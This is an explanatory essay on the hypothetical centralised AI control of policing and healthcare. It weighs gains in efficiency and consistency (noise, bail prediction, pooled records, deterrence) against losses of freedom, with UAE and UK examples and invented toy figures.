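# Centralised AI control of policing and healthcare: efficiency and individual freedom

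## What one AI system for policing and healthcare would be

Under centralised AI control of policing and healthcare, a state would let one piece of software decide whom the police stop and which patients get which treatment. So far this is hypothetical. The software would be an optimising system, which chooses actions to make a stated measure, called its objective, as high or as low as possible. The objective might be recorded crime or cost per patient. Supporters expect fewer offences and earlier treatment for less money. Opponents expect people to lose freedom, though they disagree about what kind.

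Nobody has reported a government that runs both services with one AI system, but parts of such a system exist. The United Arab Emirates is putting AI into ordinary government transactions on a large scale, and British ministers want to link police data and set national police targets. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, uses AI to screen some requests for treatment in its WISeR programme. US immigration police have also obtained data from Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes.

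In the 1960s and 1970s, governments tried to manage whole economies by computer. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed a research institute in Moscow, proposed a network to process information for the Soviet economy, and between 1971 and 1973 Salvador Allende's government in Chile built Project Cybersyn for a similar purpose. Those schemes dealt mainly with goods and transport, whereas police and doctors make decisions about particular people, and their mistakes can deprive someone of liberty or damage their health.

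### Four features

Arguments about such a system tend to run together four things that can exist apart.

Pooled data is records from many offices that one person or program can search together. Pooling alone does not automate decisions, because a detective or a surgeon can read the combined records and still make up their own mind.

A common objective means that many offices are judged by the same measure. It doesn't require a computer, since a minister can create one by giving every police force the same burglary target.

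An automated decision takes effect without anyone having to approve it. A speed camera that sends out fines makes automated decisions using hardly any pooled data. Human review means that a person checks the system's recommendation and has authority to change it, so the decision is at most partly automated.

The remaining feature is that nobody outside the organisation that made a decision can overturn it on appeal. Police states that used paper files also had this feature.

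Centralisation means bringing data, rules or decisions from many offices under one system or authority. A state can centralise a great deal and still let people appeal to the courts. Most of the promised gains need only one or two of the features. For example, spotting that two hospitals have prescribed drugs that clash takes pooled data, and treating like cases alike takes a common rule. Hardly any of the gains depend on abolishing appeals. The exception is the time and money saved, since appeals are slow and expensive, and an optimising system with orders to cut costs would count them as a cost like any other.

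Fiction writers have imagined all four together. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), a single distant machine controls robots whose objective is to serve people and guard them from harm. The robots take away dangerous tools and sports, then most other activity, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy, so that enforcement and medicine become one service. In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (from 2012), a network called the Sibyl System scans citizens' mental states and gives each person a "crime coefficient". Police guns unlock only against someone whose number is too high, and people with milder readings go to therapy. The system turns out to consist of human brains, many taken from criminals whom its own scan could not detect, and no court oversees it. Both works depict the complete form, in which the harm comes from a system that meets its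 objective, though neither is evidence about real software.

### Discretion and three senses of freedom

Discretion is an official's or clinician's authority to depart from the usual decision in a particular case. A constable uses it when she lets off a driver who is speeding to a hospital, and a doctor uses it when he admits a patient whose test result falls just short of the threshold. Because the authority belongs to the official or clinician rather than the person affected, it can be used to single people out as well as to spare them. Taking it away from constables and doctors moves the choice to whoever writes the software's rules, so it does not by itself make the public more or less free.

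Whether the public loses freedom depends on which kind of freedom is meant. Non-interference, close to what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, means that nobody stops, punishes or obstructs a person. Non-domination, an idea that Philip Pettit did most to revive, is more demanding because it requires that nobody even have the power to interfere with a person at will. The usual example is a slave who is not free even though a kind master never interferes. Room for unplanned action means being able in practice to do what no rule-maker foresaw or approved, including breaking a rule and facing the consequences.

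A person can lose one of these three kinds of freedom and keep another. Suppose a man drinks a beer in a park every evening, against a by-law. A camera sees him, but the software never fines him because it calculates that a fine would cost more than it is worth. If the operator can change that calculation at any time and no court would hear his complaint, he has lost non-domination even though nobody has interfered with him. If the city then fits a gate that will not open for anyone carrying alcohol, he also loses room for unplanned action, and he would lose it even if an elected council had voted for the gate and a judge would hear his complaint. An ordinary fine under a published law, with a right of appeal, interferes with him but leaves him under nobody's arbitrary power and free to bring his beer again if he is willing to pay.

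### A toy model

The place of freedom in an optimising system is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a system must choose one policy for a city. For each policy it computes a score,

S = a × crime + b × untreated illness + c × cost,

and it picks the policy with the lowest score. The weights a, b and c state how much each harm counts. Let a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, so that one untreated illness counts as much as two offences.

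The figures in the table are invented. Crime and untreated illness are measured in cases per 1,000 residents a year, and cost is in arbitrary units. Interference is the number of times per 1,000 residents a year that the police obstruct someone acting lawfully or the health service overrides a patient's choice.

| Policy | Crime | Untreated illness | Cost | Interference | Score without freedom | Score with interference weighted at 2 |
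|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate services | 60 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 220 | 240 |
| Pooled records, human decisions | 50 | 30 | 75 | 20 | 185 | 225 |
| Full automation | 30 | 25 | 65 | 60 | 145 | 265 |

When freedom is left out, full automation wins with a score of 145. The figures were deliberately chosen to favour it. It does best on crime, illness and cost, so it would win under any positive weights for those harms. The score omits freedom rather than penalising it, so 60 interferences produce the same score as 10.

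The score can also include a term, v × interference, where v is the weight on freedom. Full automation is still best when v is below 1, pooled records with human decisions are best between 1 and 3.5, and separate services are best above 3.5. At v = 2, the case in the last column, pooled records have the lowest score, 225. But a weight still allows savings to offset interference. If the cost of full automation fell from 65 to 20 and nothing else changed, its score would fall from 265 to 220, and the system would switch to it. Residents would then face three times as much interference as under pooled records.

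A fixed limit could instead require that interference not exceed 25, whatever the score. This would rule out full automation, however large its savings, and make pooled records the best remaining option. Compared with full automation, the city would have 20 more offences and 5 more untreated illnesses per 1,000 residents each year, or 20,000 offences and 5,000 illnesses in a city of a million. Someone who finds those figures intolerable has a real argument for using a weight or a looser limit.

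No version of the model captures non-domination or room for unplanned action. The interference column covers only non-interference. Non-domination depends on who may change v, or raise the limit from 25 to 70, and on whether anyone can stop them, which no row in the table shows. Room for unplanned action is hard to count because things that people never try leave no record. The model also treats the crime figures as true, whereas a real system would work from recorded crime, the offences that people report and the police write down.

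### How far governments have gone

Abu Dhabi intends to be the first "AI-native" government by 2027. The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* describes a plan to spend AED13 billion (about $3.5 billion) over 2025 to 2027, introduce more than 200 AI tools, run all government operations on a state-controlled cloud, and automate every process. Residents mostly use the system through an app called TAMM, which offers over 1,150 services. In January the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2026) claimed that AI resolves 95 per cent of requests in the app, and that a feature named AutoGov handles licence renewals and medical appointments before anyone asks. The department's 95 per cent figure does not show how many of the requests required any judgement.

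Abu Dhabi has automated routine decisions and pooled some data, although keeping records in one government data centre does not mean that one program reads them all together. It publishes measures of convenience, such as visits saved and satisfaction, but nothing resembling a single objective for crime or health. Wesam Lootah, a director general at the department, told Fast Company Middle East, in *Inside Abu Dhabi’s race to build an AI-native government*, that a human steps in when a case needs one. That human works for the same government, so this is internal review rather than outside appeal. AutoGov may renew a medical appointment, but the department does not claim that it chooses treatments or directs police. Lootah said that breaking things was "simply not an option in high-stakes domains like health and public safety".

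The federal government of the UAE has the larger target. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of government sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little or no human intervention. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) reported that ministries would be assessed on how fast they adopted the tools. The Cabinet approved the framework in May. Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* reported that the two-year target still stood in late November, and that Microsoft and Google Cloud were among the firms that would train more than 80,000 federal employees.

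Ministries under the federal plan are thus all judged partly on speed. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, describes the aim as a better quality of life, but a ministry judged on speed has a reason to automate first and check quality later. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, Al Olama also described the plan's most centralised element, a "control tower" to which every federal agent must connect. The tower logs each agent's actions and reasoning, and both people and AI systems audit the logs. The data it pools is about the agents, not about citizens. The government also wants ministries to reuse citizens' data so that they don't ask for the same information twice. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes the August design guide that contains this principle.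 Under the guide, designers must also obtain a customer's consent before an agent acts.

It is unclear whether the half will include police or health decisions. The first federal agents cover procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. Al Olama told the same audience that about 30 per cent of services carry too much risk for AI at present, without naming them, and that a decision affecting someone's livelihood is a "red line". Read strictly, that would keep agents away from arrests and most refusals of treatment. It would also seem to restrict the tax agent, since an audit can ruin a small business, so it matters whether the agent makes the decision or only prepares the file. By his account, the institution that deploys the agent is responsible. He mentioned no outside body that could reverse its decision, and the government itself conducts the audits he described.

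England and Wales come closer on policing, mainly through data and targets. *From local to national*, a UK government white paper from January 2026, proposes a National Police Service that would absorb the National Crime Agency, counter-terrorism policing and several coordinating bodies, and could set binding standards for technology and data. It also proposes cutting the number of local forces, now 43. The elected commissioners who oversee those forces accept the case for a national service but reject a reduction to nine regional "mega-forces", according to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *APCC responds to fresh calls for policing to modernise*. As of late November, the national service was still a proposal.

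Under the white paper, the government would bring back national targets for police forces and, in extreme cases of failed leadership, the home secretary's power to dismiss a chief constable. The targets would be a traditional kind of common objective, pursued by people rather than optimised by software.

The plans go furthest in pooling data. Police forces would have to share data into designated national datasets, a single decision-maker would control the main ones, and a new National Data Integration and Exploitation Service would link them. Investigators would get AI tools to analyse the contents of mobile phones, and the American software company Palantir is developing some of these tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). Palantir also runs a pilot called Nectar with Bedfordshire Police and two neighbouring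 forces. It is meant to give a "single, unified view" of data from nine forces and eventually to go national, according to documents that Bedfordshire Police released to Liberty Investigates for *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* quotes the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on a wider ambition. She said she had wanted, as justice secretary, to use AI to achieve what Jeremy Bentham attempted with his panopticon, a prison in which one unseen guard could watch every inmate, so "that the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was talking about the criminal justice system, and the white paper does not include this ambition as a policy.

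People, by contrast, still make the decisions. PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, opened in June 2026 to test AI tools and help forces adopt them. It takes no operational decisions and does not host the models that forces use day to day. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes clear that chief officers remain responsible. The centre's first tasks are clerical or investigative, such as preparing case files and searching CCTV. Software can still influence a decision that a person formally makes. At the launch, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, recalled that an AI model had invented a football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv, and that this error had entered West Midlands Police's decision-making.

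Published budgets for PoliceAI differ because they cover different things. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, Jones committed "a minimum of £75 million" over three years to the centre itself. The white paper's £115 million, also over three years, covers the whole programme of police AI and automation, including PoliceAI, facial recognition vans, redaction software and help with non-emergency calls. Adding £26 million for a national facial recognition system makes £141 million, which is presumably the "£140 million" in the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Some commentary, including RUSI's *Police Reform at a Glance*, attributes the entire £115 million to the centre, an easy mistake because the white paper's summary mentions the two together.

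England and Wales also have outside bodies that can examine what the police do. The High Court heard a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition (cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist) and dismissed it in April 2026. The data protection regulator has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*). In November the government promised a law and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments (Biometric Update, *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). Later that month, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

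These plans involve healthcare only as a source of data, and none gives police software any say over medical treatment. The white paper proposes a national crime map, to which the government would later try to add health and education data. Liberty Investigates, in *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*, raised the possibility that Nectar could search the health records of people who report rape. A police spokesperson replied that the tool only brings up information the police already hold and that an officer or staff member checks everything. This only partly answers the concern, because police files can already contain a victim's medical history, and a search across nine forces' records would make it much easier to find.

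## The case from fewer errors and less waste

The British plans leave decisions about individual cases to people. Advocates of going further start from how much those people disagree. Two constables may each catch a teenager with a little cannabis, and one gives a warning while the other makes an arrest. Two doctors may see the same borderline test result, and only one orders a scan. The teenagers and the patients are treated differently only because of who was on shift, whereas a single system with one rule would treat identical cases alike.

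Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein wrote a book about it in 2021. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and comparing their answers. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* describes an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters to vary by about 10 per cent, when the actual figure was about 55 per cent. The Los Angeles Review of Books explained in its review of the book that some noise arises within one person, whose decisions can shift with mood or the weather. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein said a court is like a lottery when the outcome depends on which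 judge is assigned.

### How noise adds to error

Noise is unfair, and it also makes decisions less accurate. Bias is the average error in a set of judgements. Noise, in the same arithmetic, is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter around their own average. Statisticians often measure total error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, which makes large mistakes count for much more than small ones. The result always splits into two parts:

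mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a patient's true risk of a heart attack is 20 per cent, and four doctors estimate it from the same file.

| Doctor | Estimate (%) | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| Average | 25 | 5 | 150 |

The doctors' average estimate of 25 is off by 5 points, and this bias adds 25 to their mean squared error. Their individual estimates lie 15, 5, 5 and 15 points from that average. This noise adds 125, the mean of the squared distances, which brings the total to 150. Software that always answered 25 for a patient like this would have the same bias and use no more medical knowledge, but its mean squared error would be 25 because it would have no noise.

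By the same calculation, software that always answered 35 would have a bias of 15 points and a squared error of 225, which is worse than that of the doctors who disagree. In this example, a perfectly consistent rule is more accurate than the doctors only if its bias is below about 12 points.

In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein defends the use of algorithms in government agencies. He argues that they prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors because they eliminate noise, the unwanted variation in people's judgments. They can also avoid the mental shortcuts that bias people. He accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data reflect it. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he extends the case to medicine, where doctors deciding whether to test for a heart attack show what he calls Current Symptom Bias and Demographic Bias.

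Kahneman wanted less automation than this. He told Nesterak that a rule can replace judgement when the task is fairly simple, as with the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborn babies. For harder work such as judging, he preferred to structure the human decision, so that a judge would assess each part of a case separately, on the facts, and form an overall impression only at the end. He also knew how hard it is to impose uniformity on professionals. Congress passed a law for binding sentencing guidelines in 1984, and after the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, noise in sentencing returned to roughly its old level and the judges were happier.

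Software is not always free of noise. A fixed formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, but a large language model may answer one question in two ways, and two clerks may enter the same event differently before any formula runs. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but warns that such technical matters decide whether it holds in practice. The equation also requires a true answer from which to measure error. A doctor can check whether a patient had a heart attack, but nobody can look up the correct sentence for a burglary, so the case for one rule in sentencing rests on equal treatment alone. Some apparent noise in a file is a doctor or constable responding to something the file doesn't record.

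### The New York bail study

Advocates' best-known evidence comes from bail decisions. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only one risk, that the defendant would fail to return to court. Judges were therefore making a prediction, which researchers can check against what defendants did.

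*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of about 750,000 defendants from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning program on defendants whom judges had released, using information the judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record. The program then ranked other defendants by risk, and the researchers simulated jailing the riskiest first. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date, but violent crime also fell, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

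Much of the improvement came from correcting bias as well as noise. *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), based on a lecture by Sunstein, reports that judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear and 62.7 per cent were arrested again. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were lenient with dangerous people facing a minor charge and jailed safe people facing a serious one. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the study's researchers, later found that judges were also more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed in their police photographs.

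The main difficulty in the study was that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man for threatening a witness in the courtroom. If the file omits the threat, the program will estimate his risk from released defendants with similar files, who made no threats, and will underestimate it.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences in how strict judges are. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lenient judges release 90 people in every 100 and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the 90 people released by the lenient judges, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the program pick the 10 riskiest for jail. That leaves 80 free, the same number as under the strict judges, so the researchers can compare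 the two groups without guessing what anyone would have done. The Blog of the APA reports that, by this kind of comparison, the strictest judges could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2 per cent as many people.

The check works only for jailing more people than the lenient judges did. The headline simulation also frees people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how they would behave from defendants with similar records. That makes the headline figures less secure than the finding that judges often misjudge risk. A later New York study by Ashesh Rambachan supports that finding. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported.

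Experience in real courts has been less encouraging than the simulation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which a judge received advice from a risk score in some cases and none in others. The advice did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. The researchers also calculated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have produced worse results. The trial tested a different tool from the New York program, so it doesn't refute the earlier study, and language models have improved a great deal since. But it counts against assuming that any algorithm will beat a judge. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It also finds substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to the advice.

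### Pooling a nation's records

Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the database company Oracle, wants AI to use nearly all of a government's data, far more than the charge and criminal record that the New York program mostly relied on. At a summit in Dubai in February 2025, he told Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, that a government's information is spread across about 3,000 separate databases, and that the "missing link" was to "unify all of the national data". Once an AI model could read it, officials could "ask whatever question you like", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*.

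Ellison said that to improve its population's health, a country must provide its diagnostic data, electronic health records and genomic data, and the World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025) records his promise that AI would also save governments "vast amounts of money". Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) adds procurement, infrastructure and borders to the list. He expected the combined data to expose fraud and allow earlier diagnoses.

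An invented case illustrates his reasoning. Police find a man staggering and slurring his words outside a station and arrest him for being drunk. He has diabetes, and his blood sugar is dangerously low. His doctor's records show the diabetes, but the officers cannot see them. With a combined record, they would call an ambulance, and the man would avoid both a cell and a possible coma. The officers made the mistake because they lacked a fact that another office held, not because they were careless or biased, so better training or a stricter rule would not have helped. Pooling records would also cut waste, such as a hospital repeating a blood test because it cannot find the first result.

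Ellison gave no estimate of the savings, and he has an interest in the proposal because Oracle sells databases to governments. He also funds the Tony Blair Institute, which published a report on a British National Data Library two weeks after the conversation in Dubai, according to Democracy for Sale's *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*. None of this makes the argument wrong. A clearer problem is that a single store of records is a more valuable target for thieves, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that American officials had blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government for a break-in at the Treasury two months earlier. The man outside the station also needs the police to see only one fact about him, which doesn't require letting them search his genome.

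At a meeting with financial analysts in September 2024, Ellison had said that AI would watch the footage from police officers' cameras and "if there’s a problem, AI will report that problem". He then extended the idea to everybody else. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, quotes his prediction that citizens "will be on their best behavior" because "we’re constantly recording and reporting everything that ...". Fortune (2025) later reported his one-word summary of the arrangement, "supervision".

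The remark about officers belongs with the argument about error because software could check all of their footage, whereas a supervisor cannot watch every hour and may prefer to ignore a colleague's misconduct. Cameras alone do not guarantee good behaviour, though. Hetzner cites a Miami-Dade officer whose colleagues' cameras did not deter him from using excessive force on a football player stopped for speeding. The force suspended him after the footage helped to expose him.

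The remark about citizens is a different proposal, because it would correct the public's behaviour rather than officials' mistakes about the public. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney object to it in Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, concluding that "The chilling effects are the point." They quote only the sentence about citizens. The sentence about officers makes Ellison's plan more even-handed than they suggest, but officers and citizens would still be in unequal positions. Officers would be watched at work, where their employer can already supervise them, while citizens would be watched in their own time by a state that can arrest them. Ellison did not propose in either talk that one system should run both policing and healthcare, but such a system would combine the cameras from his first talk with the database from his second.

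### Hayek's objection

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek published the classic objection to centralisation, in an argument against central economic planning. He wrote that the knowledge a planner needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" (quoted in *Crowd Capital in Governance Contexts*, 2017). *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) distinguishes two difficulties for planners in his argument. Much local knowledge is tacit, so the people who have it cannot easily put it into words or rules. It also changes quickly, so a centre that managed to collect it might act too late.

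Policing and medicine are full of such knowledge. A constable may know that a couple who shout every Friday are usually harmless, and notice that tonight one of them has gone quiet. A nurse sees that a patient is paler than yesterday before any test shows a change. Hayek's remedy was the market, where prices show what is scarce without anyone having to explain why. Police forces and public hospitals mostly do without prices, so in their case his argument favours leaving decisions with the people on the spot.

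Advocates reply that computers have changed the facts Hayek relied on. Adrian Brown, who then ran the Centre for Public Impact, wrote for the RSA in 2015 that "Hayek is wrong", or at least no longer right. He reported that large American landlords had let central software set rents instead of local managers, with consistently better results. He thought the same would hold wherever decisions are repeated, draw on varied information and have measurable outcomes, and he expected health and justice to follow.

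Later events have weakened Brown's rent example. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a leading maker of such software, alleging that it helped landlords to coordinate rents. Central pricing may well have done better for the owners, but tenants would have measured success differently. A reader made a related point in a comment on the article, saying that a company can aim for profit, while a government has many aims that are hard to measure. Traffic software can improve the flow at a junction, for example, but people still have to decide how much of the street to give to cyclists.

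Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a more careful version of the reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that powerful AI shifts control towards the centre by turning tacit local knowledge into a form that others can use and by increasing how much information one decision-maker can process. For example, hospital software might learn from thousands of recorded consultations what experienced nurses notice, even if no nurse could explain it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

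*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes between where information sits and where the computing happens. A faster computer helps only with the computing. To move the information, somebody has to record it, which in practice means more cameras, sensors and forms. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that recording more could ever be enough. In the Khaleej Times in 2023, he quoted Hayek's remark that the knowledge in question "cannot enter into statistics" and suggested that no language model could overcome that.

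A small test from an unrelated field gives Hayek some support. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared people's forecasts of how they would rate films with those of recommender systems, which learn from many users' ratings, and found that the people did better. A viewer's memory of a director's earlier work, or a friend's enthusiasm, reaches the system only if the viewer reports it. Rating films is very different from surgery, and people may be worse at predicting their own health than their own taste. Still, the result suggests that a medical system should ask patients what they expect and want before it decides anything.

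Hayek allowed for something like this in his essay, writing that local knowledge can be used only if decisions are left to the person who has it "or are made with his active cooperation". A central system could work with dispersed knowledge if people kept supplying it, but it is doubtful that they would tell a doctor's computer the truth if the police could read their answers. Even Sunstein, in the lecture on the Blog of the APA, grants that algorithms may lack knowledge of what is happening on the ground, and that some people can then do better. In his best case, bail, the judge decides mainly from a file. The argument for a central rule is much weaker for the couple who shout on Fridays, because the useful information has to be gathered on the spot.

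### One mistake for everyone

An error in a shared rule also affects every office that applies it. In a hypothetical example, 100 benefit offices each decide 1,000 cases a year, and each office has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the law and getting all its cases wrong that year. On average, 5 offices fail and make 5,000 wrong decisions in total. If the offices err independently, the chance that more than 15 fail in the same year is below one in 10,000.

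If one central system decides all 100,000 cases, and experts have cut its chance of a misreading to 1 per cent, the average falls to 1,000 wrong decisions a year, a fifth of the old figure. But these errors all fall in one year out of 100, when all 100,000 decisions are wrong. Someone who cares only about the average should prefer the central system, but anyone who thinks that courts, charities and family savings can absorb 5,000 wrong decisions and not 100,000 has a reason to refuse it.

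The comparison also depends on how long faults last. In the example, every fault ends after a year. If a central fault lasted five years, the central system would average roughly 5,000 wrong decisions a year and lose its advantage. Central faults may well last longer because they are harder to notice. A claimant refused by one office can point to the next town, which would accept the claim, but when every office refuses it, the refusal appears to be what the law requires.

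Australia's Robodebt scheme followed this pattern. From 2016 Centrelink, the national welfare agency, used an automated method to look for people it had overpaid. The method took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits, the method gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. It therefore calculated that she owed money for those 13 fortnights, and she had to prove that she didn't.

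Robodebt's method was unlawful. *The hidden risks of government by artificial intelligence*, a newspaper editorial, puts the class-action settlement at A$1.2 billion for 400,000 people, a total that included refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation. The fault was simple arithmetic that officials had chosen, although the editorial calls Robodebt an AI failure. A more capable program given the same instruction would have produced the same demands. Tribunal members rejected debts of this kind on appeal in 2017, and the agency accepted those rulings but kept using the method on everyone else until late 2019.

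Advocates can fairly answer that a shared fault is also easier to repair. *The hidden risks of government by artificial intelligence* describes another Australian case, in which an automated system at Revenue NSW, a state agency, collected unpaid debts by emptying people's bank accounts, leaving some unable to buy groceries. The agency then protected every debtor with one change, a minimum balance that the system could not touch. Correcting separate errors in a hundred offices would have taken far longer. The Robodebt victims could also sue together because the same error had harmed them all. But a faulty rule is repaired only after somebody with the power to change it admits that it is wrong, and the editorial reports the state ombudsman's warning that ordinary complaints often cannot achieve this.

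A government could lower the risk by trying a new rule in a few districts first and comparing them with the rest. It would then have to tolerate, for a while, some of the unequal treatment that a single rule is meant to end. The New York researchers could test their program against judges only because some judges were stricter than others. If one program had decided every case, they would have had no such differences to study.

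## The case from preventing crime and catastrophe

One rule for everybody, or one combined record, corrects mistakes that officials make. Another argument for central control is that it could protect people from each other. A woman who takes a taxi because she is afraid to walk home has lost some freedom, although no official has interfered with her. So has a shopkeeper who pays a gang not to break his windows. If a system stopped the attacks and the extortion, both could do more of what they want, so closer policing would make them freer.

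Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a power strong enough to keep the peace, people live in continual fear and have little reason to farm, trade or build. John Locke trusted rulers much less, but he wrote that liberty means being "free from restraint and violence from others", and that it cannot exist without law.

Crime can take away all three kinds of freedom. A mugger interferes with his victim. A gang dominates a shopkeeper even in a month when it demands nothing, because it could return at any time. A woman who fears attack can't decide on a whim to stay out late, so she loses room for unplanned action. People in poor districts often suffer most, because they can't pay for taxis or guards.

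The toy model left out the freedom that people lose to crime, because its interference column counted only what the police and the health service did. Suppose each crime takes away as much freedom as w acts of official interference. The total loss per 1,000 residents is then 60w + 10 under separate services, 50w + 20 under pooled records and 30w + 60 under full automation. At w = 1 the totals are 70, 70 and 90, so full automation is the worst for freedom. At w = 3 they are 190, 170 and 150, so it is the best. With these invented figures, the argument from security supports full automation only if w is above 2, meaning that an average crime takes more freedom from its victim than two wrongful stops would. Burglary may well meet that condition, though fare dodging does not.

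### Becker's model of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as a set of choices about public spending. The state decides how much to spend on police and courts, which helps to determine the chance that an offender is convicted, and it also decides how large the punishment is and what form it takes. *Economic Models of Crime and Punishment* (2007), a later article on his work, describes the offenders in his model as rational actors who weigh the benefits of a crime against its costs. In the simplest version, the cost they consider is

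expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of punishment

and they offend if they expect to gain more than that.

Suppose deterring a typical burglar takes an expected penalty of 50 days in prison. The state can reach 50 days in many ways, as these invented figures show.

| Chance of punishment | Sentence needed (days) | Burglars punished per 1,000 burglaries | Total days served |
|---|---|---|---|
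| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 95% | about 53 | 950 | 50,000 |

If the police catch one burglar in 20, each burglar caught must serve nearly three years, but less than two months is enough if they catch almost all of them. Someone serving a short sentence is less likely to lose a home or a marriage, and a mistaken conviction does less damage. However, as the last column shows, near-certain detection spreads the punishment for the same number of burglaries over more people without reducing the total. The total falls only if such detection also prevents burglaries.

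Before AI, the cheapest way to reach a given expected penalty in the model was usually the top row, catching few people and punishing them severely, because detection takes police officers, whereas a legislature can double a fine at almost no cost. Cheap automated detection would remove much of that reason for severity. It would also help with a problem that the economist George Stigler described in 1970. If kidnapping already carries the heaviest sentence, a kidnapper risks no further punishment by killing the victim. Milder sentences for lesser crimes leave room for heavier sentences for worse ones.

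The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. The chance of being caught mattered most. This is plausible, since many offenders don't know what sentence they face, and a tenth year in prison matters little to someone focused on the short term.

Hawaii applied the principle to people on probation. In a programme called HOPE, judges jailed them for a few days each time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment, instead of overlooking several breaches and then sending them to prison for years. In a randomised trial reported in 2009, participants were 55 per cent less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. But researchers who tested the approach in four other states reported in 2016 that it had not reduced new arrests overall. The success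 of mild but certain punishment may depend more on local judges and staff than Becker's equation implies.

Nobody has measured crime in a society that detects nearly every offence, and the police technology trials covered in a later section involve much smaller changes. The model also does not require a government to shorten sentences once detection improves. A system designed to minimise recorded crime would keep the 1,000-day sentence at 95 per cent detection if doing so deterred even a few more burglars than a shorter sentence would. It would shorten the sentence only if its objective also included the cost of prisons or the harm to prisoners.

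### Equal treatment through full detection

The enforcement gap is the difference between the offences the law defines and those the authorities detect and punish. When the gap is wide, somebody has to choose which offenders to pursue, and the police can pick people they dislike. Black and white Americans use cannabis at similar rates, but the American Civil Liberties Union reported in 2020 that black people were 3.6 times as likely to be arrested for possessing it. Supporters of perfect enforcement, which means punishing or preventing every breach of a law, say it would end such disparities because the police would no longer choose which offenders to pursue.

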